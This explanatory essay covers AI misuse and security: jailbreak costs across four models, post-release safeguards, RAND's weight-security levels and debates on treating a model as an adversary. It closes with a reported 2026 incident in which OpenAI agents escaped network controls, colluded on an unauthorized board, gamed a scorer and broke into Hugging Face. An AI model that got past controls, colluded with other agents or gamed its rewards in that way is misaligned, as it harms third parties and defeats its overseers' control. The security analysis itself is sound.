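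Bengio and colleagues also report that sophisticated attackers who get ten tries succeed about half the time. If each try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and an attacker with 50 tries would succeed about 97% of the time. Real tries aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a developer should care how many tries it allows before suspending an account. The figures come from developers' own tests of models released up to July 2025, and the success rate had been falling slightly.

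White-box access has become more common too, because anyone can download an open-weight model and compute its gradients. Some of the criticism of the older research is therefore out of date. Real attackers may still prefer simple methods, but a chatbot's developer can't assume that they lack the access needed for more complicated ones.

### The price of a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of finding one, which is close to the kind of measurement Apruzzese and colleagues had found missing. The team, from the research organization FAR.AI, tested four leading models in July 2026 on requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than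 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 guided by experts | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

A person of ordinary means can afford $58 or $278. These prices cover only finding the jailbreak, for an attacker who has a toolkit like FAR.AI's. An attacker without one might need more time, but copying a working jailbreak from a forum costs almost nothing.

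The zeros don't prove that two of the models are secure. If one random jailbreak in 1,000 worked on a model, 1,000 attempts would still have about a 37% chance of finding none. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. These attacks are powerful but often more complex and expensive. Developers can therefore learn much more from the results about attackers who rely on widely available methods than about determined experts.

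An attacker refused by one model can try another. Suppose 100 people want help with a weapon and would each spend up to $500. If three developers raise the price of a jailbreak to $10,000 and a fourth leaves it at $58, all 100 can still get help, provided the fourth model knows enough. Relative security doesn't help here, because making one model harder to jailbreak than the others may only send attackers to a competitor, leaving their intended victims no safer.

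For this reason, Timm and colleagues propose a minimum standard that would require all leading developers to resist a set of common jailbreaks, using defenses that some of them already have in their products. They recommend several independent checks on what the user asks, how the model reasons and what it answers, so that one check may catch an input that gets past another. The standard is not meant to cover the worst case, and they say that a model can meet it and still be insecure.

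### Safeguards against more capable users

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) covers 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict how people use a model after its release, such as filtering its answers, limiting how fast a customer can send requests, and checking customers' identities. It rates each one against attackers of low, medium and high capability.

| Attacker | Mechanisms rated adequate, out of 20 |
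|---|---|
| User with low capability | 13 |
| User with medium capability | 6 |
| User with high capability, such as an intelligence service | 3 |
| State that runs the model on its own machines | 0 |

Most of the mechanisms depend on the company that runs the model cooperating and reporting honestly. A state running its own copy of the model on its own computers can switch off the filters and ignore the limits. Ansari rated 17 of the 20 mechanisms inadequate against such a state and the other three partly effective. One of the three is cryptographic signing of the actions a model takes with outside tools, which a state could defeat only by gaining access to the signing keys.

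These are one researcher's judgments, not test results. A second person independently rated how ready seven of the mechanisms were for use, but not which attackers they would stop. The counts also don't measure the share of attacks prevented, since one good filter may prevent more than several ways of keeping records.

Ansari's ratings may also be too favorable. When companies had built the same mechanism differently, he generally rated the strongest version, reasoning that a regulator could require it. He noted that an attacker can choose the company with the weakest version. FAR.AI's results suggest this choice matters a great deal, because the number of successful expert-guided jailbreaks ranged from none to 385 across the models it tested.

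Users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to restore dangerous knowledge that developers had trained models to "unlearn." Leaving that knowledge out of the original training data seems to be a more durable safeguard. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse to fine-tune it for a suspicious customer, but loses that control if someone steals the model.

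### Five classes of thief

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and whoever copies them has the model. The American research organization RAND (2024), in a report on securing weights, cited an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $78 million. Someone who has the weights of such a model can produce a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) for less than half a cent. At least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked, and the leak could not be reversed.

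RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable class of operation:

| Security level | What it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks on nobody in particular |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or pick victims opportunistically |
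| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The classes describe operations, so the same agency can appear in both of the last two rows. RAND's fourth class covers operations that a leading state can carry out more than 100 times a year, while the fifth covers operations that even the most advanced states rarely carry out. A developer choosing between SL4 and SL5 therefore has to judge both how skilled a state is and how much that state wants the developer's model, which are the two axes of Bellovin's grid.

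Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At SL1 a company needs basics such as a second proof of identity at login. At SL2 it keeps the weights only on servers, not on employees' laptops. RAND warns that SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3 staff can use the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy. (An AI model that works inside the company could become an insider too, which raises separate problems.)

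SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. The limit helps because a leading model's weights can reach terabytes. If the hardware lets out 100 kilobytes a second, a thief needs about 116 days to copy one terabyte, even if he controls every computer inside. That rate is still fast enough to send a lot of ordinary text.

RAND cautions that estimating what a theft would cost the attacker, as with an attack tree, can be a misleading way to choose a security level when the attacker is a state. Suppose a way to break into a web browser costs $500,000 to develop. A criminal might have to spend all of that to attack one company. A state agency that uses the same method on 50 targets spends $10,000 on each, and if it has already developed the method for another purpose, the next target costs it very little.

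Publicly known thefts are also a poor guide. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. The experts disagreed more about the capabilities of states than about those of weaker attackers. RAND's scores are rough averages of their opinions, so the scores are least reliable for state attackers, who matter most at SL4 and SL5.

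### What developers have promised

Many developers publish policies that call for stronger protection as their models become more dangerous. RAND observed in 2024 that these policies often define their levels by the attackers a model should be safe from, but hadn't yet set out concrete security measures. RAND's five security levels were meant to help supply those measures.

By November 2025 at least 12 companies had such policies, according to Bengio and colleagues. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also strengthened security and monitoring for new models, because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Outsiders can't easily judge "stronger security" unless the developer names the attackers it is supposed to stop. For example, a company could improve from SL1 to SL3 and remain open to theft by any leading intelligence agency.

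Protection against the top class of attackers is still mostly a plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements, says SL5 "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the most capable institutions. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for a national effort to reach it. He also expects AI to make less well-funded attackers more dangerous, so developers may eventually need measures meant for states to stop other attackers too.

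Guarding a model's weights doesn't protect the research ideas used to build it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that someone can give away an important research idea in a brief conversation, or by letting a visitor see a screen. A rival state that learned enough this way could train a similar model, though it would still need the computers and the data.

### Whether stopping novices is enough

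A developer could reasonably plan for weak attackers if those attackers account for most of the harm its model adds. A lone attacker may lack knowledge that a model can supply, whereas a state with a weapons program already has scientists.

Suppose 1,000 people a year want to use a model for a serious attack, and each has one chance in 1,000 of succeeding with its help and none without it. On average, one attack succeeds each year. Safeguards that stop 950 of these people reduce the average to one every 20 years, even though 50 people a year still get through.

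But those 50 will probably be the most skilled. If each of them has one chance in 50 of succeeding, they alone account for an average of one attack a year, and the same safeguards reduce the total only from 1.95 attacks a year to one. The value of stopping novices depends on how much the model helps people at each skill level, which may vary with the kind of attack. For cyberattacks, CSIS concluded that mid-level groups gain more from AI than novices do, so safeguards that stop only novices are less useful there.

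A single expert can also undo the protection for everyone by spending weeks finding a jailbreak and then publishing it, because novices can copy it without effort. Companies do block jailbreaks that circulate widely, so Timm and colleagues expected ones copied word for word from public sources to work less well. They adapted the underlying tricks instead, so blocking the exact wording gives only partial protection. The harm from a published jailbreak therefore depends partly on how quickly the developer notices it and how general the fix is.

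A developer can't patch model weights once they are stolen. Still, a state that steals them has good reasons to keep them to itself, and novices gain nothing from the theft as long as it does. The danger to the public grows if the weights then leak from the state, as the EternalBlue exploit leaked from the NSA.

If a stolen copy had a 10% chance of becoming public each year, safeguards against novices would have a 90% chance of lasting one year but only a 59% chance of lasting five. Few models would need protection for that long, because open-weight models soon catch up. A leak therefore does the most damage in the months after a model is finished. A developer that can't afford SL5 permanently might get much of the benefit by restricting access to each model's weights most tightly during those months. That wouldn't help against a state that wants the model for its own use, because the state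 benefits as soon as it has a copy.

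## When AI developers should treat the model itself as the adversary

A developer that keeps out thieves and blocks jailbreaks still has to decide how far to trust its own model. Models now write code and run programs on company computers, so a company that follows the "assume breach" rule has to include the model's accounts among those that might be compromised. No rival planted the model, and its developer trained it to be helpful, but training may have produced a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Researchers disagree about whether to plan for that as they would for a hostile employee.

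### How a clever system strains its design

In *AI safety mindset*, an article on the reference site Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that a smarter-than-human AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right. But he thinks that to get that result, designers have to look for flaws much as a security engineer does. Flaws matter even if the system isn't hostile, because a powerful system searches for whatever scores best on its objective. A designer who expects a particular outcome is therefore claiming that every other possible outcome scores lower, including those the designer never thought of.

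His main example is AIXI, a mathematical design for an AI that maximizes the number it receives through a reward channel. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that programmers would control the channel and use it to train the system. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing the channel from them. AIXI would then be working as designed, since it does nothing except maximize that number.

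Suppose a system can choose among a million plans, and one of them scores higher than the plan its designer wanted but does serious harm. A system that looks at 100 plans at random has one chance in 10,000 of finding it. A system that looks at all million will find it and choose it. The designer's mistake is the same, but it is much more likely to cause harm in the stronger system.

Yudkowsky compares this to the difference between a bridge and a cipher. An engineer needs one design that stands up, while a cryptographer needs one that withstands every attack. A long list of failed attacks doesn't prove that the next one will fail.

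Yudkowsky wants designers to rely on fewer assumptions, not just imagine more attacks. His dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), written for MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, uses the example of a password file. Someone with ordinary paranoia thinks of ways to read the file and blocks each one. Someone with a security mindset dislikes having to assume that nobody can read it, and looks for a way to check passwords without storing them, which also protects against methods nobody has thought of. Nobody has found an equivalent for a smarter-than-human AI, and Yudkowsky starts by presuming that the next proposal will fail.

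### Five reasons to assume the worst

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, agreed with Yudkowsky about systems that search for flaws. But in 2021 he noticed that he had been confusing this reason for pessimism with others. His post *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* separates these reasons and, for each, gives a different reply to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched.

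| Reason to assume the worst | Example | Reply to "that is far-fetched" |
|---|---|---|
| Something is optimizing against you | A misaligned AI proposes plans to ten human reviewers | The plan is strange, but the AI is selecting for strange plans that work |
| Most of the possibilities are bad | Most models that training could produce are misaligned | It isn't far-fetched, so let's argue about the proportions |
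| You want a general solution | Researchers assume they can't inspect a model's internal workings | Perhaps, but a method that works here should also work in easier cases |
| Your effort matters most there | An optimist works on cases that go worse than she expects | Yes, but this is where I can make the most difference |
| Many unlikely things could go wrong | A terrorist joins the team that labels training data | Yes, but there are many such dangers and we should remove them |

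Mary Phuong, who gave Shlegeris suggestions, proposed separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to work on cases where they do. Someone who thinks a model is searching for flaws is making a prediction, which an opponent can answer by showing that nothing is selecting for bad actions, or that such actions don't exist or are too hard to find. These answers don't work against a researcher who wants a general solution, because she already grants that the situation may be rare. An opponent would have to show her that her assumptions make the problem impossible to solve.

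The argument about effort has some mathematics behind it. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − h))

Here a is the progress researchers have made and h is how hard the problem turns out to be. The slope of the curve is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of success. The slope is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.01 when P is 1% or 99%, so a little progress raises the chance of success about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1% or 99%.

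A researcher also has to weigh how likely each case is. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the problem is easy, with a 99% chance of success, and a 10% chance that it is hard, with a 50% chance of success. Progress in the hard case is worth 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, while the same progress in the easy case is worth about 0.009, so she should work on the hard case even though she thinks it is less likely.

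The same curve implies that a pessimist should work on cases that are better than expected. Shlegeris cites Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, in which a character considers a careless project so unlikely to succeed that small improvements to its security aren't worth her time.

When a project faces many unlikely, unrelated dangers, removing only some of them still helps, because the rest don't adapt in response. If 100 such dangers each have a 0.5% chance of ruining the project, there is about a 39% chance that at least one will. Removing half of them reduces this to about 22%.

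### One bad model in a thousand

Shlegeris had noticed that he was confusing a misaligned model with the process that trains it. Developers train models with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction improves the model's score. A misaligned model might search for ways to do harm, so blocking some of them achieves little if the model can find others. SGD doesn't search for harm, so the risk of it producing a dangerous model depends on how common such models are among those it could produce.

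Suppose ten of 10,000 options are disastrous. The options could be models that training selects from, or actions that a misaligned model chooses from.

| Bad options left | Picked at random | Picked by an opponent who can examine 1,000 options | Picked by an opponent who can examine them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 65% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 41% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 10% | 100% |

Removing nine of ten bad options cuts the risk from a random pick by 90%, but it doesn't help against an opponent who can examine every option. Shlegeris had such an opponent in mind when he wrote that blocking some strategies isn't much progress. Removing most of the bad options helps a lot against an opponent with limited time or skill, like the realistic adversaries in ordinary security.

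Chance may determine whether training produces a misaligned model, but that model can then choose its actions to cause harm. If training produces a misaligned model one time in 1,000, and such a model always finds a way to do harm, the risk is 0.1%. Making misaligned models half as common reduces the risk to 0.05%, but blocking half of the harmful actions leaves it at 0.1% because the model can still take the others.

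The figure of one in 1,000 is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Shlegeris mentions an argument by Hubinger and colleagues that training has more ways to arrive at a deceptive model than at a reliably aligned one. If they are right, bad models could be the usual result even though SGD is not an adversary.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) favors whatever scores well, so training does not pick a model at random. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that many training methods use a second AI system to score the first. If the scorer has a flaw, training rewards the model for exploiting it, because doing so raises the score. The post rates this risk as high for methods that train on such scores and lower for methods that only imitate human examples, though these ratings are subjective. It adds that the "adversary" might in practice be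 a fairly stupid process like SGD.

Repeated testing can have a similar effect. Suppose one model in 1,000 is harmful, and a test passes every harmful model but only one good model in ten. A developer who keeps training new models until one passes has about a 1% chance of ending up with a harmful one, ten times the original rate. Even if SGD doesn't optimize for harm, a flawed score or test can make harmful models more common.

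### Whether the assumption makes the problem impossible

A commenter on Shlegeris's post expected most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible, but was more hopeful that methods based on what researchers observe in today's models would keep working as models improved. The commenter appears to be Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, because he mentions writing a PhD thesis on worst-case assumptions and a comment in the discussion links to a 2016 paper by Steinhardt and Percy Liang as the commenter's own.

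If new data can be anything, no method is guaranteed to predict it, so researchers have to assume something. In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) tried to estimate how often a model errs on unfamiliar data without knowing the right answers, while assuming as little as possible. Their main assumption was that the data divide into three parts that are independent of one another once the right answer is fixed.

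A simplified version uses three spam filters that are equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes. If each is right 90% of the time, all three agree on about 73% of messages. If each is right 70% of the time, they agree on about 37%. Someone who sees only how often the filters agree can therefore work out how accurate they are. But if the filters make the same mistakes, they can agree and all be wrong. Steinhardt later wrote that the paper's statistical assumptions weren't really reasonable and that the method was too brittle in practice. Because he had been pessimistic about everything else, the result depended heavily on the one thing he did assume.

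Another commenter replied that the goal matters as much as the assumption about the adversary. A forecaster can't guarantee good predictions against an enemy who controls the data, but can guarantee to do almost as well over time as the best of a fixed group of advisers. The commenter hoped, but did not claim to know, that keeping a robot from deliberately murdering its owner would be similarly achievable.

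Attempts to defend models support Steinhardt so far. FAR.AI's researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Their program won 97% of its games, although its training used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Go programs should be unusually hard to exploit because they are built to beat an opponent. The researchers estimated only a 20% chance that someone will solve this weakness before AI transforms the world, and a 35% chance that nobody ever will. They therefore preferred alignment methods that still work when some of the AI systems involved are vulnerable.

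Redwood was then trying to make a language model withstand deliberate attacks. Steinhardt expected complete success to be impossible with the available techniques, but he still saw value in trying because he thought the team would learn interesting things.

### Whether a trained model resembles an attacker

AI researcher Quintin Pope rejected the comparison with security in a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky. He argued that a training method that produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time is close to a complete solution, because stochastic gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat the method. Attackers do adapt, so a filter that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none.

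Pope also thought that machine learning systems tolerate changes unusually well. Researchers can swap neighboring layers of a model with little loss of performance, while changing the order of steps in a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. He accepted that users attack models, but observed that ChatGPT wasn't trying to jailbreak itself. He also granted that a bad enough failure would create a hostile intelligence, but argued that this future AI can't sabotage the research that comes before it. He wanted researchers to avoid creating such an AI, since a method that could withstand any hostile intelligence was probably impossible.

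He and Shlegeris agree that the training process is not an adversary. They disagree more about how reassuring that is. A 1% failure rate per generation of models gives almost a 10% chance of at least one failure over ten generations. Whether that is close to a solution depends on how much harm one misaligned model could do.

Defenders of the security mindset made two other replies. The first was that training searches for a program that scores well on the objective and data developers choose, so whether the result is hostile depends on how well they choose. Developers should therefore ask how their choices could go wrong, even if nobody is attacking. The second was that more capable AIs are better at finding out what is true, so if developers rely on a false assumption for safety, a more capable AI is more likely to discover that it is false.

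*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) complained that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had filled their book with parables and analogies instead of evidence. Barnett and his colleagues were also defending their own AI work against critics who said it would destroy the world. But the complaint is reasonable, because an analogy with cryptography can't establish how trained models behave.

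### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began testing its models' hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models were running with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

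OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate: Wijk and Cotra from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

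OpenAI had launched at least 20,000 agents, so at most about 6% used the board. But by the afternoon of July 11, the vast majority of the agents then using it were taking part in the attack. A developer who had tested agents one at a time could have badly underestimated how many would join the attack after meeting other agents.

The agents were trying to get a passing score. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI describes the aim a little differently, as finding or stealing the solutions.

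Many of the agents had tasks they probably couldn't do. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of the 198 may only be very hard, but the test's creators had warned that a fraction might be impossible.

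OpenAI also found that it had rewarded similar behavior in training. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, gained access to where the original was stored and copied it. Another had to give a social media post a particular time on a site that offered no way to set one, so it took control of the machine and changed the time directly. Both agents received rewards. Probing of this kind became more common during one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack.

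### An adversary, a limited one, or a bad task

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents, but others saw it as a warning. METR's Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the incidents of six months earlier, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), thought it matched pessimists' predictions more closely than he had thought possible.

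The task was badly specified, which explains a lot of what happened. The agents had goals they couldn't reach honestly, and they had learned in training that going out of bounds could be rewarded. This is close to what Yudkowsky described with AIXI. It also fits Pope's view that developers prevent bad behavior by not rewarding it, which he admitted isn't easy.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks, so they hadn't simply misunderstood their instructions. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer code for any task. They still went on to attack Hugging Face because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the code. OpenAI had not built that check, so they could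 have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

That mistake is also evidence that the agents were not a worst-case adversary, which would not have wasted days on an obstacle that didn't exist. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and had changed two of the stolen credentials before OpenAI contacted it about them. Neither investigation describes the agents as seeking power or trying to hurt people. They are better described as a bounded adversary with a narrow aim, though one skilled enough to discover unknown flaws and use them to move through well-protected systems.

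Hugging Face would have had to deal with the same intrusion whatever the agents' goals were. The IETF's definition of an attack leaves out motive for a similar reason. A developer therefore has good reason to plan for a skilled intruder on the computers that agents can reach, even if it believes its models aren't malicious. Pope's observation that attacks come from users and not from the model no longer holds for agents like these.

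Motive matters more when a developer decides what to change in training. Removing broken tasks would solve the problem if they were the whole cause, but if the models had learned to treat every obstacle as something to break through, other hard tasks would set off the same behavior. The rise in cheating during training and similar incidents elsewhere make the second explanation more likely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, in a study that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had already documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. CyberScoop reports that the behavior had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the breach.

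OpenAI's experience with models cheating in training also complicates Pope's comparison. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the tricks it has seen, but that others slip through as tasks get more complex and models more capable. Fixing most of the tricks didn't end the problem because SGD, though it wasn't plotting against the patches, kept reinforcing whatever tricks still worked.

How often the behavior occurs still matters a great deal. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. But if, to use invented figures, the share of agents that break into other systems fell from 5% under the research conditions to 0.05% under the public ones, a million long tasks would still produce 500 break-ins.

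These conclusions about motive are less certain than the record of what the agents did. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which defined their scope and could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called this AI analysis "very credulous" and said the agents' own reasoning often swayed it, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

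Experiments could do more to settle the matter than further reading. Researchers could run the same models on only solvable tasks, or without messages from other agents, and count how often the models still attack something. They could also offer the agents a more harmful way to pass and see whether they take it. METR has asked developers to give outside investigators enough access to run the models involved and examine their training.
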